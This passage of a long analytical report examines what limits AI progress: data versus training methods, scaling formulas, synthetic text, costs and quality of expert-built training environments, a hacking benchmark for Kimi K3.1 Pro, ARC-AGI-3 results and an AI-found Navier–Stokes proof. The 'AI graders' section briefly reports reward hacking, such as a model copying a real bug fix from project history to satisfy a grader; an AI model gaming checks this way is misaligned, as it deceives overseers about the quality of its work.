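- 8 from better data

Only the total is a measurement. Byrnes chose plausible factors that multiply to 600, so the 8 for data is a guess.

One exchange under the essay shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether data or methods produced an improvement. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. A commenter offered this as evidence for better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books, which could explain the difference just as well.

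### Yearly recipes crossed with yearly data

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a small version of the experiment that Millidge had proposed. They chose one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on combinations of recipe and collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from Reddit-selected pages like those used to train GPT-2, to UltraFineWeb, a filtered selection from the whole web. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

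At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest budget tested, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

The gain from data probably came from quality rather than quantity. By a common rule of thumb, a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP would then have about 300 million parameters and use 6 billion tokens. Even the 2019 collection was larger than that, so none of the models should have been short of text.

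If the two gains were independent, using the new text and the new recipe together would cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. But Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds over six years to 1.57⁶, or about 15. Even the top of their stated range, 1.65 a year, gives only about 20. At the central estimate, a model that already had the new text therefore gained only a further factor of 15 / 12.0, or 1.25, from the new recipe.

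Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and predicted each score by adding a fixed number of points for the recipe and a fixed number for the text. These predictions explained 88% of the variation in scores. Both findings can be true, because one is about test scores at a single compute budget and the other is about savings in compute. With a fifteenfold saving, the 2025 combination matches the 2019 one at about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the newer recipe may help less in such small runs. The unexplained 12% could also include a consistent shortfall when both the text and the recipe are new, especially as Patel and Han trained each combination only once.

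For forecasting, 15 is the safer number. The combined progress is a third of what multiplying the separate gains would give. Averaging over the two possible orders, as with ImageNet, attributes about 72% of the joint gain to data and 28% to recipes on a logarithmic scale.

Patel and Han point out several limits of their own experiment:

- Their models were tiny. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may be able to absorb it. Filtering hard also leaves less text, so a large model would have to read it dozens of times, which works worse than using a bigger collection of lower average quality.
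- The tests were easy and favoured ordinary English prose. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. It might have done better on tests of law or programming.
- Most of the collections are selections from one archive of web pages, Common Crawl. Better filters can't go on improving a fixed stock of pages forever. The experiment did not test text that experts or models had written specially for training.
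- Much work on methods makes large training runs possible in the first place, for example by keeping them stable across thousands of chips. A comparison of small runs gives no credit for that.

### Changes that pay off at scale

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the sources of this gain. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made little difference, and the largest gain was less than a factor of 2. A newer way of representing word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function (a simple operation inside the network) by 1.17, and different schedules for the size of the training steps by less than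 1.05.

These gains also shrank in combination. Multiplying the separate estimates gives a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but at that small scale it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T's engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than the Model T did because the parts don't fit together. Swapping one component at a time therefore exaggerates what each one contributed. The same may be true of Patel and Han's recipes and text.

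These small gains fall far short of a 22,000-fold improvement. Gundlach and colleagues found that changes whose advantage grows with compute may explain the gap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example of an algorithm that saves a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower level, which takes more compute to reach. They then projected this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the amount of compute they assign to notable models in 2023.

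| Change | Projected gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times |
| From the 2020 rule for choosing model size to the 2022 rule | 3.7 times |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The total is very uncertain because the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the two learning curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, making the difference in their steepness 25% smaller or larger changes the total to 485 or 35,860, respectively. The first two changes still account for most of the gain in either case.

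Switching from the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule partly meant using more data. Under the 2020 rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train on about 1.9 times as much text and use the rest for a larger model. Under the 2022 rule, known as Chinchilla after the model trained with it, the developer would train on about 3.2 times as much text. Developers could benefit from the better rule only if they had the extra text.

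Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may have a similar effect. Gundlach and colleagues credit them with reducing compute by a factor of about 2. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* cites experiments in which using an eighth of the parameters at a time reduced compute by a factor of 3, and using a thirty-second reduced it by a factor of 6. But the full benefit required training on three and six times as many tokens per active parameter, respectively. An automated researcher that found more methods like these would save compute but run short of text sooner.

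### Why the gap is not a measure of data

Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360 falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, but the difference is not necessarily due to data. An earlier version of their study left a gap of only about a factor of 3, which the person who shared Millidge's essay on a discussion forum at first attributed to data.

A coauthor of the study rejected this reading in the comments. The study doesn't test data. Its figure for better datasets, at most a factor of 3, comes from other people's work, and Gundlach and colleagues considered it too uncertain to include in the total. The remaining gap could come from data selection, but also from better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small untested innovations, or errors in the projection.

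Both this study and the 2024 estimate use prediction loss to measure performance, which can miss most of the benefit of better data. If a developer replaces random web pages in its training data with clear explanations of science, the model may answer many more exam questions correctly while getting no better, or even a little worse, at predicting random web pages. Patel and Han instead used test scores, which show this benefit.

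The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, after the transformer had replaced the LSTM, and uses the best model size for every combination, so it leaves out both of the large changes in Gundlach and colleagues' table. Both studies found modest gains from other improvements in method, 3.7 times in one and 2.6 times in the other. Byrnes's guess for the same category, less than tenfold since 2018, is consistent with both.

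Compute probably explains more of the differences between models than either data quality or method does. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes an analysis of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, in which scale alone explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. But developers normally use part of any extra compute to train on more text, so scale partly reflects the amount of data.

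### How much text a larger model would save

People learn language from far less text than models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that someone who takes in 2,000 words an hour encounters about 200 million words by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, somewhere between 50,000 and a million times as much.

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and the human brain is larger than any current model. It has about 100 trillion connections, and Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. Perhaps models only need to grow. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla paper, contains a formula that can test this idea:

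L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from over 400 training runs.

Suppose a developer has divided a fixed amount of compute between N and D in the best way. At that point, shifting a little compute from the model to the data gains exactly as much as it loses, which means that

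α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

The loss from limited size is then β/α times the loss from limited data. Now let the model become infinitely large. Its second term falls to zero, so the third term can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the total loss is back where it was. The model can therefore manage with less data, D′, where

D / D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original constants, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, this comes to 1.84^3.51, or about 8.5. An infinitely large model would need about 8.5 times less text, whatever the size of the model it replaced.

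The original constants are slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read 240 of the results off a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit gives about 20, which matches the Chinchilla team's other methods and the model they trained.

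The formula itself may also be too simple. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that it makes systematic errors when a model is very large or very small for its data. The paper raises the sum of the second and third terms to a power, which lets the effect of model size depend on the amount of data, and vice versa. The derivation above works the same way for this version, because the power applies to both sides and cancels.

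| Constants | α | β | Saving from an infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla fit | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' correction | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, earlier public runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Meta's own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

In practice, developers often train smaller models on more text than these rules recommend, because small models are cheaper to run. Enlarging such a model would reduce the text it needs by a larger factor. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model could match one trained on 100 times the recommended number of tokens per parameter while using about 160 times less text. That reduction is still hundreds of times too small to explain a 50,000-fold difference, let alone a millionfold one.

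All these figures assume that current methods will keep working the same way at sizes far larger than any researchers have tested. If that assumption holds, making models larger can't by itself let them learn from as little text as people do.

### Whether people really need so little

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that the comparison between how much data language models and people need to learn is unfair. A child hears words while seeing, touching and moving, and this experience may contain as much data as a frontier model's training text. People also start with useful assumptions about the world. In an experiment by Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the experimenters disguised its ladders, enemies and other objects, players took over twenty minutes.

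Byrnes replied that more than 99% of the data from a person's senses is visual, yet people blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else. Patel makes a similar argument about deaf people, and doubts that evolution could have supplied the missing training. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store the parameters of a frontier model. Evolution could still have supplied a good learning method, which needs much less storage.

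Even after heavy discounting, the gap between how efficiently people and models learn from text leaves a lot of room for better methods. If an automated researcher found a way to match human efficiency, the existing stock of text would last far longer. Finding such a method might take mostly thought and experiments, but nobody knows how hard it would be. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* predicts that most ways of closing the gap would use more compute than current models do.

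Developers may not need to close the gap in data efficiency between models and people. Patel notes that a person who had to read all the world's public code before becoming a programmer would never be worth training. But a company has to train a model only once and can then run it for billions of tasks, so it can use data inefficiently where the text exists.

### Text written by models

*RePro* (2025) cites a forecast that the supply of human text online will soon run out. Developers can train on the same text several times, but each further pass improves the model less. They can also use models to generate more text.

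*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared two kinds of synthetic data. A model either rephrased existing web pages, as cleaner prose or as questions and answers, or wrote textbook-style material. The comparison used over a thousand models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on different mixtures. According to the summary in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), rephrased text made up about 30% of the best mixtures that included it. Rephrased text alone was worse than natural text. But the fitted curves suggest that models trained on a mixture could eventually reach a lower loss than models trained on natural text alone, so rephrased text seems to do more than save compute.

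A possible objection is that the model writing the new documents is often stronger than the model trained on them, and passes on what it learned from its own, larger supply of text. That would not help a developer already at the frontier. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* describes a 2025 experiment in which the writing model had learned only from the text it was meant to extend. A model with 3 billion parameters still improved by training on the new documents.

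*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Its method, SynPro, generates new text from a limited set of human documents and takes account of the model that will train on it. Measured by how much fresh human text would have worked equally well, SynPro got 5.2 times as much out of the documents as repeating them did, and 3.0 times as much as the rephrasing method in *RePro*. The researchers conclude that developers have underused existing text rather than exhausted it.

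SynPro's gain, a factor of 5.2, would cover a little over two years of growth in training text if compute keeps growing at its recent rate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of text should grow with the square root of compute, so it would roughly double every year.

It may also be smaller for frontier models. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* reports that, for models with up to 600 million parameters, paraphrases and repeated text became less useful as models grew and as they trained on more tokens per parameter. In a third study, a large model wrote mathematics for smaller ones to learn from. The benefit levelled off at about 300 billion tokens, and larger models reached that point sooner.

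Training on models' own writing also carries a risk. *RePro* cites research in which each model trained on the previous model's output and quality fell quickly. One explanation is that models leave out rare facts and unusual ways of writing, so these disappear over successive rounds. Basing every new document on a human one should reduce the problem, but the synthetic text then mostly restates existing knowledge and adds little about subjects that the original text doesn't cover.

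### How much automated researchers could speed up

Small models improved a lot when they were trained on better text with the same method, though nobody has published a comparable experiment with frontier models. Most newer methods have each saved only a little compute when the text stayed the same. The transformer saved far more, and its savings seem to have grown with scale. Letting a model think longer before it answers also helps. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times the training compute.

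Hundreds of millions of people wrote the original text, most without knowing that a model would learn from it. Researchers then chose what to keep, increasingly using trained filters. As Ryan Greenblatt has suggested, an AI could do most of that selection if it had the compute to test its choices.

If automated researchers had existed in 2019, they could probably have found much of the twelvefold gain from better text years earlier. They would now have less to find in the same web pages and would depend more on synthetic text, methods that learn more from each document, and records of work that people have never put online.

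## Expert-made training tasks for language models

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. Much of what AI companies sell requires other skills, such as fixing a bug in a large program or filling in a spreadsheet, which developers teach in later stages called post-training. Developers got the text for pretraining almost free from the web, but they have to commission much of the data for post-training, often from people who do these tasks for a living.

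### Demonstrations, rubrics and environments

The simplest method is demonstration. An expert writes a good answer or records the steps of a task, and the model learns to predict the demonstration token by token, as it did with web pages. But a clean demonstration seldom includes a mistake, so the model doesn't learn how to recover from one.

For work with no single right answer, experts write rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. A rubric for a legal memo might award two points for noticing that a contract ends if the company changes owner. A language model can then use one expert's rubric to score thousands of attempts.

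An RL environment gives the model something to act on, such as a copy of a program's code or an imitation of a booking website. Each task in it has an instruction and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, report that one imitation website can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one.

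The model learns by comparing its own attempts. In an example from the AI Engineer conference, a model attempts each of four mathematics problems 100 times. In the method that most open models use, as the newsletter SemiAnalysis explains, each attempt then gets an "advantage":

advantage = score of the attempt − average score of all attempts at that task

If 20 of the 100 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.2. Right attempts then have an advantage of 0.8 and wrong ones −0.2, and training makes the right ones more likely. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

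Tasks therefore have to be hard but not impossible. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.6%, and nearly all the compute goes to waste. Demonstrations can raise the success rate enough for practice to begin.

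### Making one task

Mechanize, a company of about 35 people, makes coding tasks for AI developers. One engineer normally takes a task from start to finish, beginning with something that the best current models get wrong. For example, a coding agent might add a page to an application that exists in several languages, and write the English text directly into the page instead of using the translation files. A careful programmer would have noticed that the rest of the application uses those files.

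The engineer builds a task in which the mistake matters, preferably one that is also hard in other ways. New employees usually underestimate the models, so the company advises them to make their first ideas ten times harder.

Next, engineers build a grader that combines tests written as code with a language model that follows a rubric. The tests are reliable, but the instructions have to spell out every detail the tests check. The language model is more flexible but may score the same work differently each time.

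Checking the grader takes the longest. The engineer has models attempt the task many times, reads the records, and works out whether each failure was the model's fault. In one example, the model was supposed to put its finished work in the "main branch", the official version of the code. It used the main branch of its own copy, but the grader checked only the original, so the model scored zero regardless of the quality of its work. After each correction, the engineer has to run the models again, which is slow when the tasks are long.

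A task takes one engineer about 40 hours, plus a review by colleagues. Even if all 35 employees did nothing else, they would finish only about 1,800 tasks a year. Coding agents already write most of the code, and the engineers mainly direct them and judge the results.

Making tasks for other professions requires people from those professions. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* describes a legal environment based on a scenario that lawyers from large firms wrote up from a real project. The lawyers also outlined all the emails, messages and documents that would surround it, and language models helped write them.

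### Spending on tasks and on compute

Firms that supply expert data and environments earn billions of dollars a year, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, and may soon earn tens of billions. Barber and Denain collected these figures:

| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Compute for training on one task | About $2,400 |
| Imitation of a website | About $20,000 |
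| Imitation of a complex product such as Slack | Up to about $300,000 |
| Environments for Anthropic, a yearly budget under discussion in September 2025 | Over $1 billion |
| OpenAI's research and development compute, projected for 2026 | About $19 billion |

The last two figures come from different companies, but the ratio is probably typical. Transformer likewise estimates that AI companies spend billions a year on outside data and tens of billions on compute.

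Data's low share of spending doesn't make compute the scarcer input. Hospitals spend far more on operating theatres than on obtaining donor kidneys, yet a shortage of kidneys limits the number of transplants. If AI companies could buy as many good tasks as they liked at today's prices, they would keep buying until another million dollars of tasks helped no more than another million dollars of compute. The low share for data would then mean only that they need less of it at those prices. But if suppliers can't make enough good tasks, companies spend less on data than they would like, and the low share is partly due to scarcity.

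Some evidence supports the second explanation. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of making more tasks of the required quality limited the company's revenue. A better test would be whether prices rise as companies order more.

The ratio also depends on what counts as data spending. Companies employ their own staff to build environments, and they use compute to generate data. Applying the guess of 20% for data generation to OpenAI's $19 billion would add $3.8 billion to data spending.

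For a single task, the costs of production and compute are much closer. A task that costs $200 to $2,000 to make uses about $2,400 of compute, enough for 320 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. A faulty $200 task can therefore waste compute worth twelve times its price. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, an essay for Mechanize by Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), describes a trade-off between a few carefully made tasks and many generated ones that are less varied and teach models less. As compute per task grows, paying experts to make better tasks becomes more worthwhile.

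### The case that experts are the limit

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and rubrics and explain their reasoning. Data firms advertise for very specific work, such as turning old documents into polished Word files or, for lawyers, writing realistic securities filings. A model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

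Patel doesn't think models are merely catching up on a general education, because a pretrained model still seems to need something like 100 professors for each new skill. An educated person can learn another programming language with far less help.

Patel also points out that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers, but they can't copy its training methods that way, so Patel infers that data drives most progress. This inference is weak because a model's answers reflect everything that made the model good, including its training methods. Copying the answers would help competitors catch up whether progress came mostly from data or from methods.

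Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs told Transformer that a shortage of experts is holding back the building of environments in many fields, not only in attacking AI systems. He warned that companies that try to go too fast will "just produce slop". Recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods, so they may not ease the shortage.

One founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed disagreed about the cause. The founder said that finding experts isn't very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. For example, contractors may secretly have a language model do the job. Both accounts could be right, because few people are very good at attacking AI systems, but there are many lawyers and accountants. For common professions, reliable checking may be scarcer than expertise. An AI could do some of that checking.

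The number of experts needed is also less of a problem if they can work at the same time. At 300 experts per skill, 10,000 skills would require three million people, which would be a huge recruiting effort but wouldn't necessarily take long.

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers find methods that need less data. The companies already employ the experts needed for that first step, and programs can check much of the work. A shortage of expert data is therefore less likely to hold back automation in AI research than in law or medicine.

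### Environments built by machines

In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft tested whether machines could build useful environments by generating imitations of applications that normally require a login, such as booking and banking sites. People wrote short descriptions of typical tasks and features. An automated pipeline expanded these into a detailed specification, generated the application with its own database, tested it against the specification, and repaired whatever failed.

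The pipeline takes the right answers from the database and confirms that each task can be solved through the application's screens. It grades a booking attempt by comparing the database before and after and checking for the correct new entry. A language model makes the final comparison, but only on narrow questions, such as whether an answer of $288 matches a recorded $287.62.

Training on twelve of these environments raised a nine-billion-parameter model's average score on 14 sets of tests from 36.5% to 67.1%. The model was trained to imitate a much larger model's successful attempts, so part of the gain came from the larger model's skill. After this imitation stage, reinforcement learning in five of the environments raised the score on tasks kept out of training from 58.8% to 68.0%.

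The quality of the environments mattered a great deal. Training in shallow environments, where the pages look right but the actions behind them don't fully work, lowered the model's accuracy on live websites from 80% to 75%. Deeper environments for the same kinds of site raised accuracy from 80% to 85% in one test and from 48% to 65% in another. Repairing a single environment, including its tasks and grader, raised the score of a model trained in it from 16.2% to 38.5%. Adding new environments kept helping after adding more recorded attempts had stopped helping.

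Machines built nearly all of these environments, and people supplied only the starting descriptions. McIntyre's warning about slop still applies, since bad environments were worse than none. Pandya and colleagues detected the damage by testing the model on live websites. An automated researcher could do the same for any skill with a realistic test that is easy to run, but might not notice the problem in a field without one.

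### AI graders

Graders that rely on a model's general judgement are less dependable. Reed reports that in SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Training makes such errors worse, because the model learns whatever the grader rewards. Barber and Denain's interviewees named this "reward hacking" as a top concern. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look through the project's later history and copy the real fix.

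AI graders do best when they have a recorded answer to compare with, as in Echoverse, or many human judgements to learn from. The AI checkers for Meta's SAM 3 image model were about as accurate as individual people, but only after training on millions of human decisions. Grading still depends on people when the result has to satisfy a customer or quality is a matter of taste.

### Whether practice carries over

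Reed doubts that models learn many skills that nobody trained them on, though it would be cheaper if they did. If practice on some tasks carried over well to others, Reed argues, companies would not need an engineer to spend a week on each failure.

One weakness of that argument is that Mechanize looks for failures that the best models still make, so its engineers don't see the ones that general training has already fixed. To measure how much training on some skills improves others, researchers have to test models on skills they left out of training. Pandya and colleagues did this on a small scale and found that practising one type of on-screen control in many forms also improved their model's use of other types and its performance on live websites.

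Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, ran a larger test in October 2026 while preparing Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. The new model had also become much better at hacking. To limit misuse, Moonshot kept the general coding tasks but removed security-related material from reinforcement learning and from "mid-training", the stage between pretraining and post-training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

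Moonshot then tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an attack that ran its own code on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
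| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without security data in the later stages | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with security data | 90.5% |

The filtered model kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points gained since K3, or 83%, so general training produced most of the improvement. But the filtered model failed on 19% of tasks, compared with 9.5% for the unfiltered model. The missing data therefore probably mattered most for the hardest tasks.

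Both versions started with some knowledge of hacking, because they were built on K3, which had already learned from a large amount of text. The Decoder reports that K3 helped with attacks when British and American government institutes tested it, and that it did better than any earlier open model but far worse than the leading American ones. Writing an attack also draws on ordinary programming skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and finding out why it crashes. The experiment shows that practice in one field can replace much of the practice in a closely related one. It provides little evidence about whether practice at coding would teach a model to negotiate or treat patients.

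### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation designed its ARC-AGI-3 test to require learning on the spot. The test consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, but the best AI models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
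|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The setups differ in what the model can remember. The standard one lets it keep short notes but discards the reasoning behind each move. The adapted one keeps the reasoning and compresses the record of a long game instead of dropping the oldest part. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how these changes helped GPT-5.6 Sol without any new training. In OpenAI's own runs, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth as much output, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The standard setup's limits on memory largely explain the lower score, which had looked like a lack of skill.

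More thinking also helped in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, where GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard setup rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. The cost of the test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000, because thinking harder about each move replaced some of the trial and error and the model solved the games in fewer moves. In the adapted setup, it scored 98.4% even at medium effort.

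GPT-6 Astra also used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels. This partly answers Patel, because it suggests that a model may need far more data than a person to acquire its general abilities and still learn a small new environment as quickly as a person.

The rise from one model to the next is harder to interpret. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) reports that AI companies commonly pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that looks almost identical to a popular test. OpenAI may have trained its later models on similar games, and we can't tell from the scores whether it did. Outside teams improved quickly too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with an open system that runs offline, although competitors built their systems specifically for this test.

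Which explanation is right may not matter much for automated research. Even if the models needed practice on thousands of similar games, a program could generate the games and check whether a player has won, without experts. The larger limit is that these games are quick to play, are easy to restart and have a clear end. A lawsuit or a sales campaign has none of these features, and doing well at one also depends on knowledge of particular people and institutions.

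### What experts would still have to supply

Better post-training data makes a large difference when the method stays fixed. In Echoverse, training in deep environments helped, while training in shallow ones did harm. But removing one field's data from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered its score by only 9.5 points, because the model learned most of the same skills from related tasks. The value of expert data on a skill therefore depends on how similar that skill is to those the model has already trained on.

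Extra thinking and better use of memory have also brought large gains without new training data, at least in games, where a model can test its ideas and get an immediate response. Thinking for longer helped only a little with translation into a language the model had barely learned, where it had no way to check a guess.

Engineers and professionals have done most of the work on environments so far, though AI already writes much of the code and many of the documents. An automated researcher could take over more of the testing and repair that fill most of an engineer's week. If people had to do only 4 of every 40 hours of this work, the same staff could make ten times as many tasks. They would spend those hours describing how the work is really done and judging whether the grader rewards the right things.

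## Games and mathematics compared with driving and robotics

A model practising a skill needs to find out whether each attempt worked. In chess, a computer can do this in seconds, and in mathematics it can check a finished proof without waiting for anything to happen in the world. A car or robot has to act first, and a mistake may take weeks of driving or handling objects to show up.

### Learning chess without human games

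DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, at first learned from databases of human games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Go is so subtle that nobody had found rules of thumb good enough to program by hand. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop of three steps:

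1. A neural network looks at the position, gives each legal move a probability p, and estimates the result of the game, v. Starting from these guesses, AlphaZero explores 800 possible continuations, mostly of promising moves. This search yields an improved set of probabilities, π.
2. AlphaZero chooses moves for both players in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
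3. Training adjusts the network to reduce its error, and the next games use the adjusted network.

Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the error is

error = (z − v)² − Σ π × log p

where Σ means adding up over all legal moves. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 20% and estimates the result at 0.3. The search finds that the move is strong and raises its probability to 80%, and the player goes on to win. The first part of the error is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, so training raises the estimate. The second part pulls the 20% towards 80%. The next search starts from better guesses and can find better moves still.

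AlphaZero needed no human games because it could train on moves found by its search, which were better than the network's first choices, and on game results determined by the rules.

| Game | Training time | Games played | Time to overtake a strong program | Final match of 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws against Stockfish |
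| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 8 hours (an early AlphaGo) | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

The games took only hours because many ran at once. DeepMind used 5,000 specialized chips to play and 64 more to train the network. On one chip, the chess games would have taken about five years, at roughly 3.7 seconds each. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need 5,000 years to play 44 million.

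AlphaZero also searched far less than its opponent, Stockfish, examining 80,000 chess positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Stockfish evaluated positions using features that human experts had designed. The same extra thinking time per move improved AlphaZero's play more than Stockfish's.

In this case compute produced the data, so a shortage of data could not hold up progress for long. People still supplied the rules, a network laid out to match the board, and the learning method. The method also depended on a perfect simulator. A computer can simulate chess exactly, but it can only approximate a real street.

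### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof checker determines which steps in a mathematical proof are valid, much as the rules of chess determine which moves are legal. Lean, the most prominent proof checker, is a programming language in which people write a statement and each step of its proof. To prove that two even numbers have an even sum, for example, one could write the numbers as 2a and 2b and their sum as 2(a + b). Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. A model can therefore make many attempts, correct the steps that fail, and later train on the proofs that pass.

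Lean can't confirm that the formal statement matches the one mathematicians cared about. If someone enters "some pair of even numbers" instead of "every pair", a correct proof will establish much less than intended. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that people still have to check that the two match.

The result in that headline concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether speeds in a flow that starts smooth could grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

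OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents found the proof. OpenAI assigned groups of agents to several famous problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). OpenAI then moved agents from the other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

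The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 hours in total, or about 440 years of full-time human work. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

Since the Lean proof was a separate last step, the agents probably spent most of the 88 hours judging unfinished arguments by reading them and running code. That work was also thinking, as were the 17 hours of formal checking, so faster agents would have shortened both.

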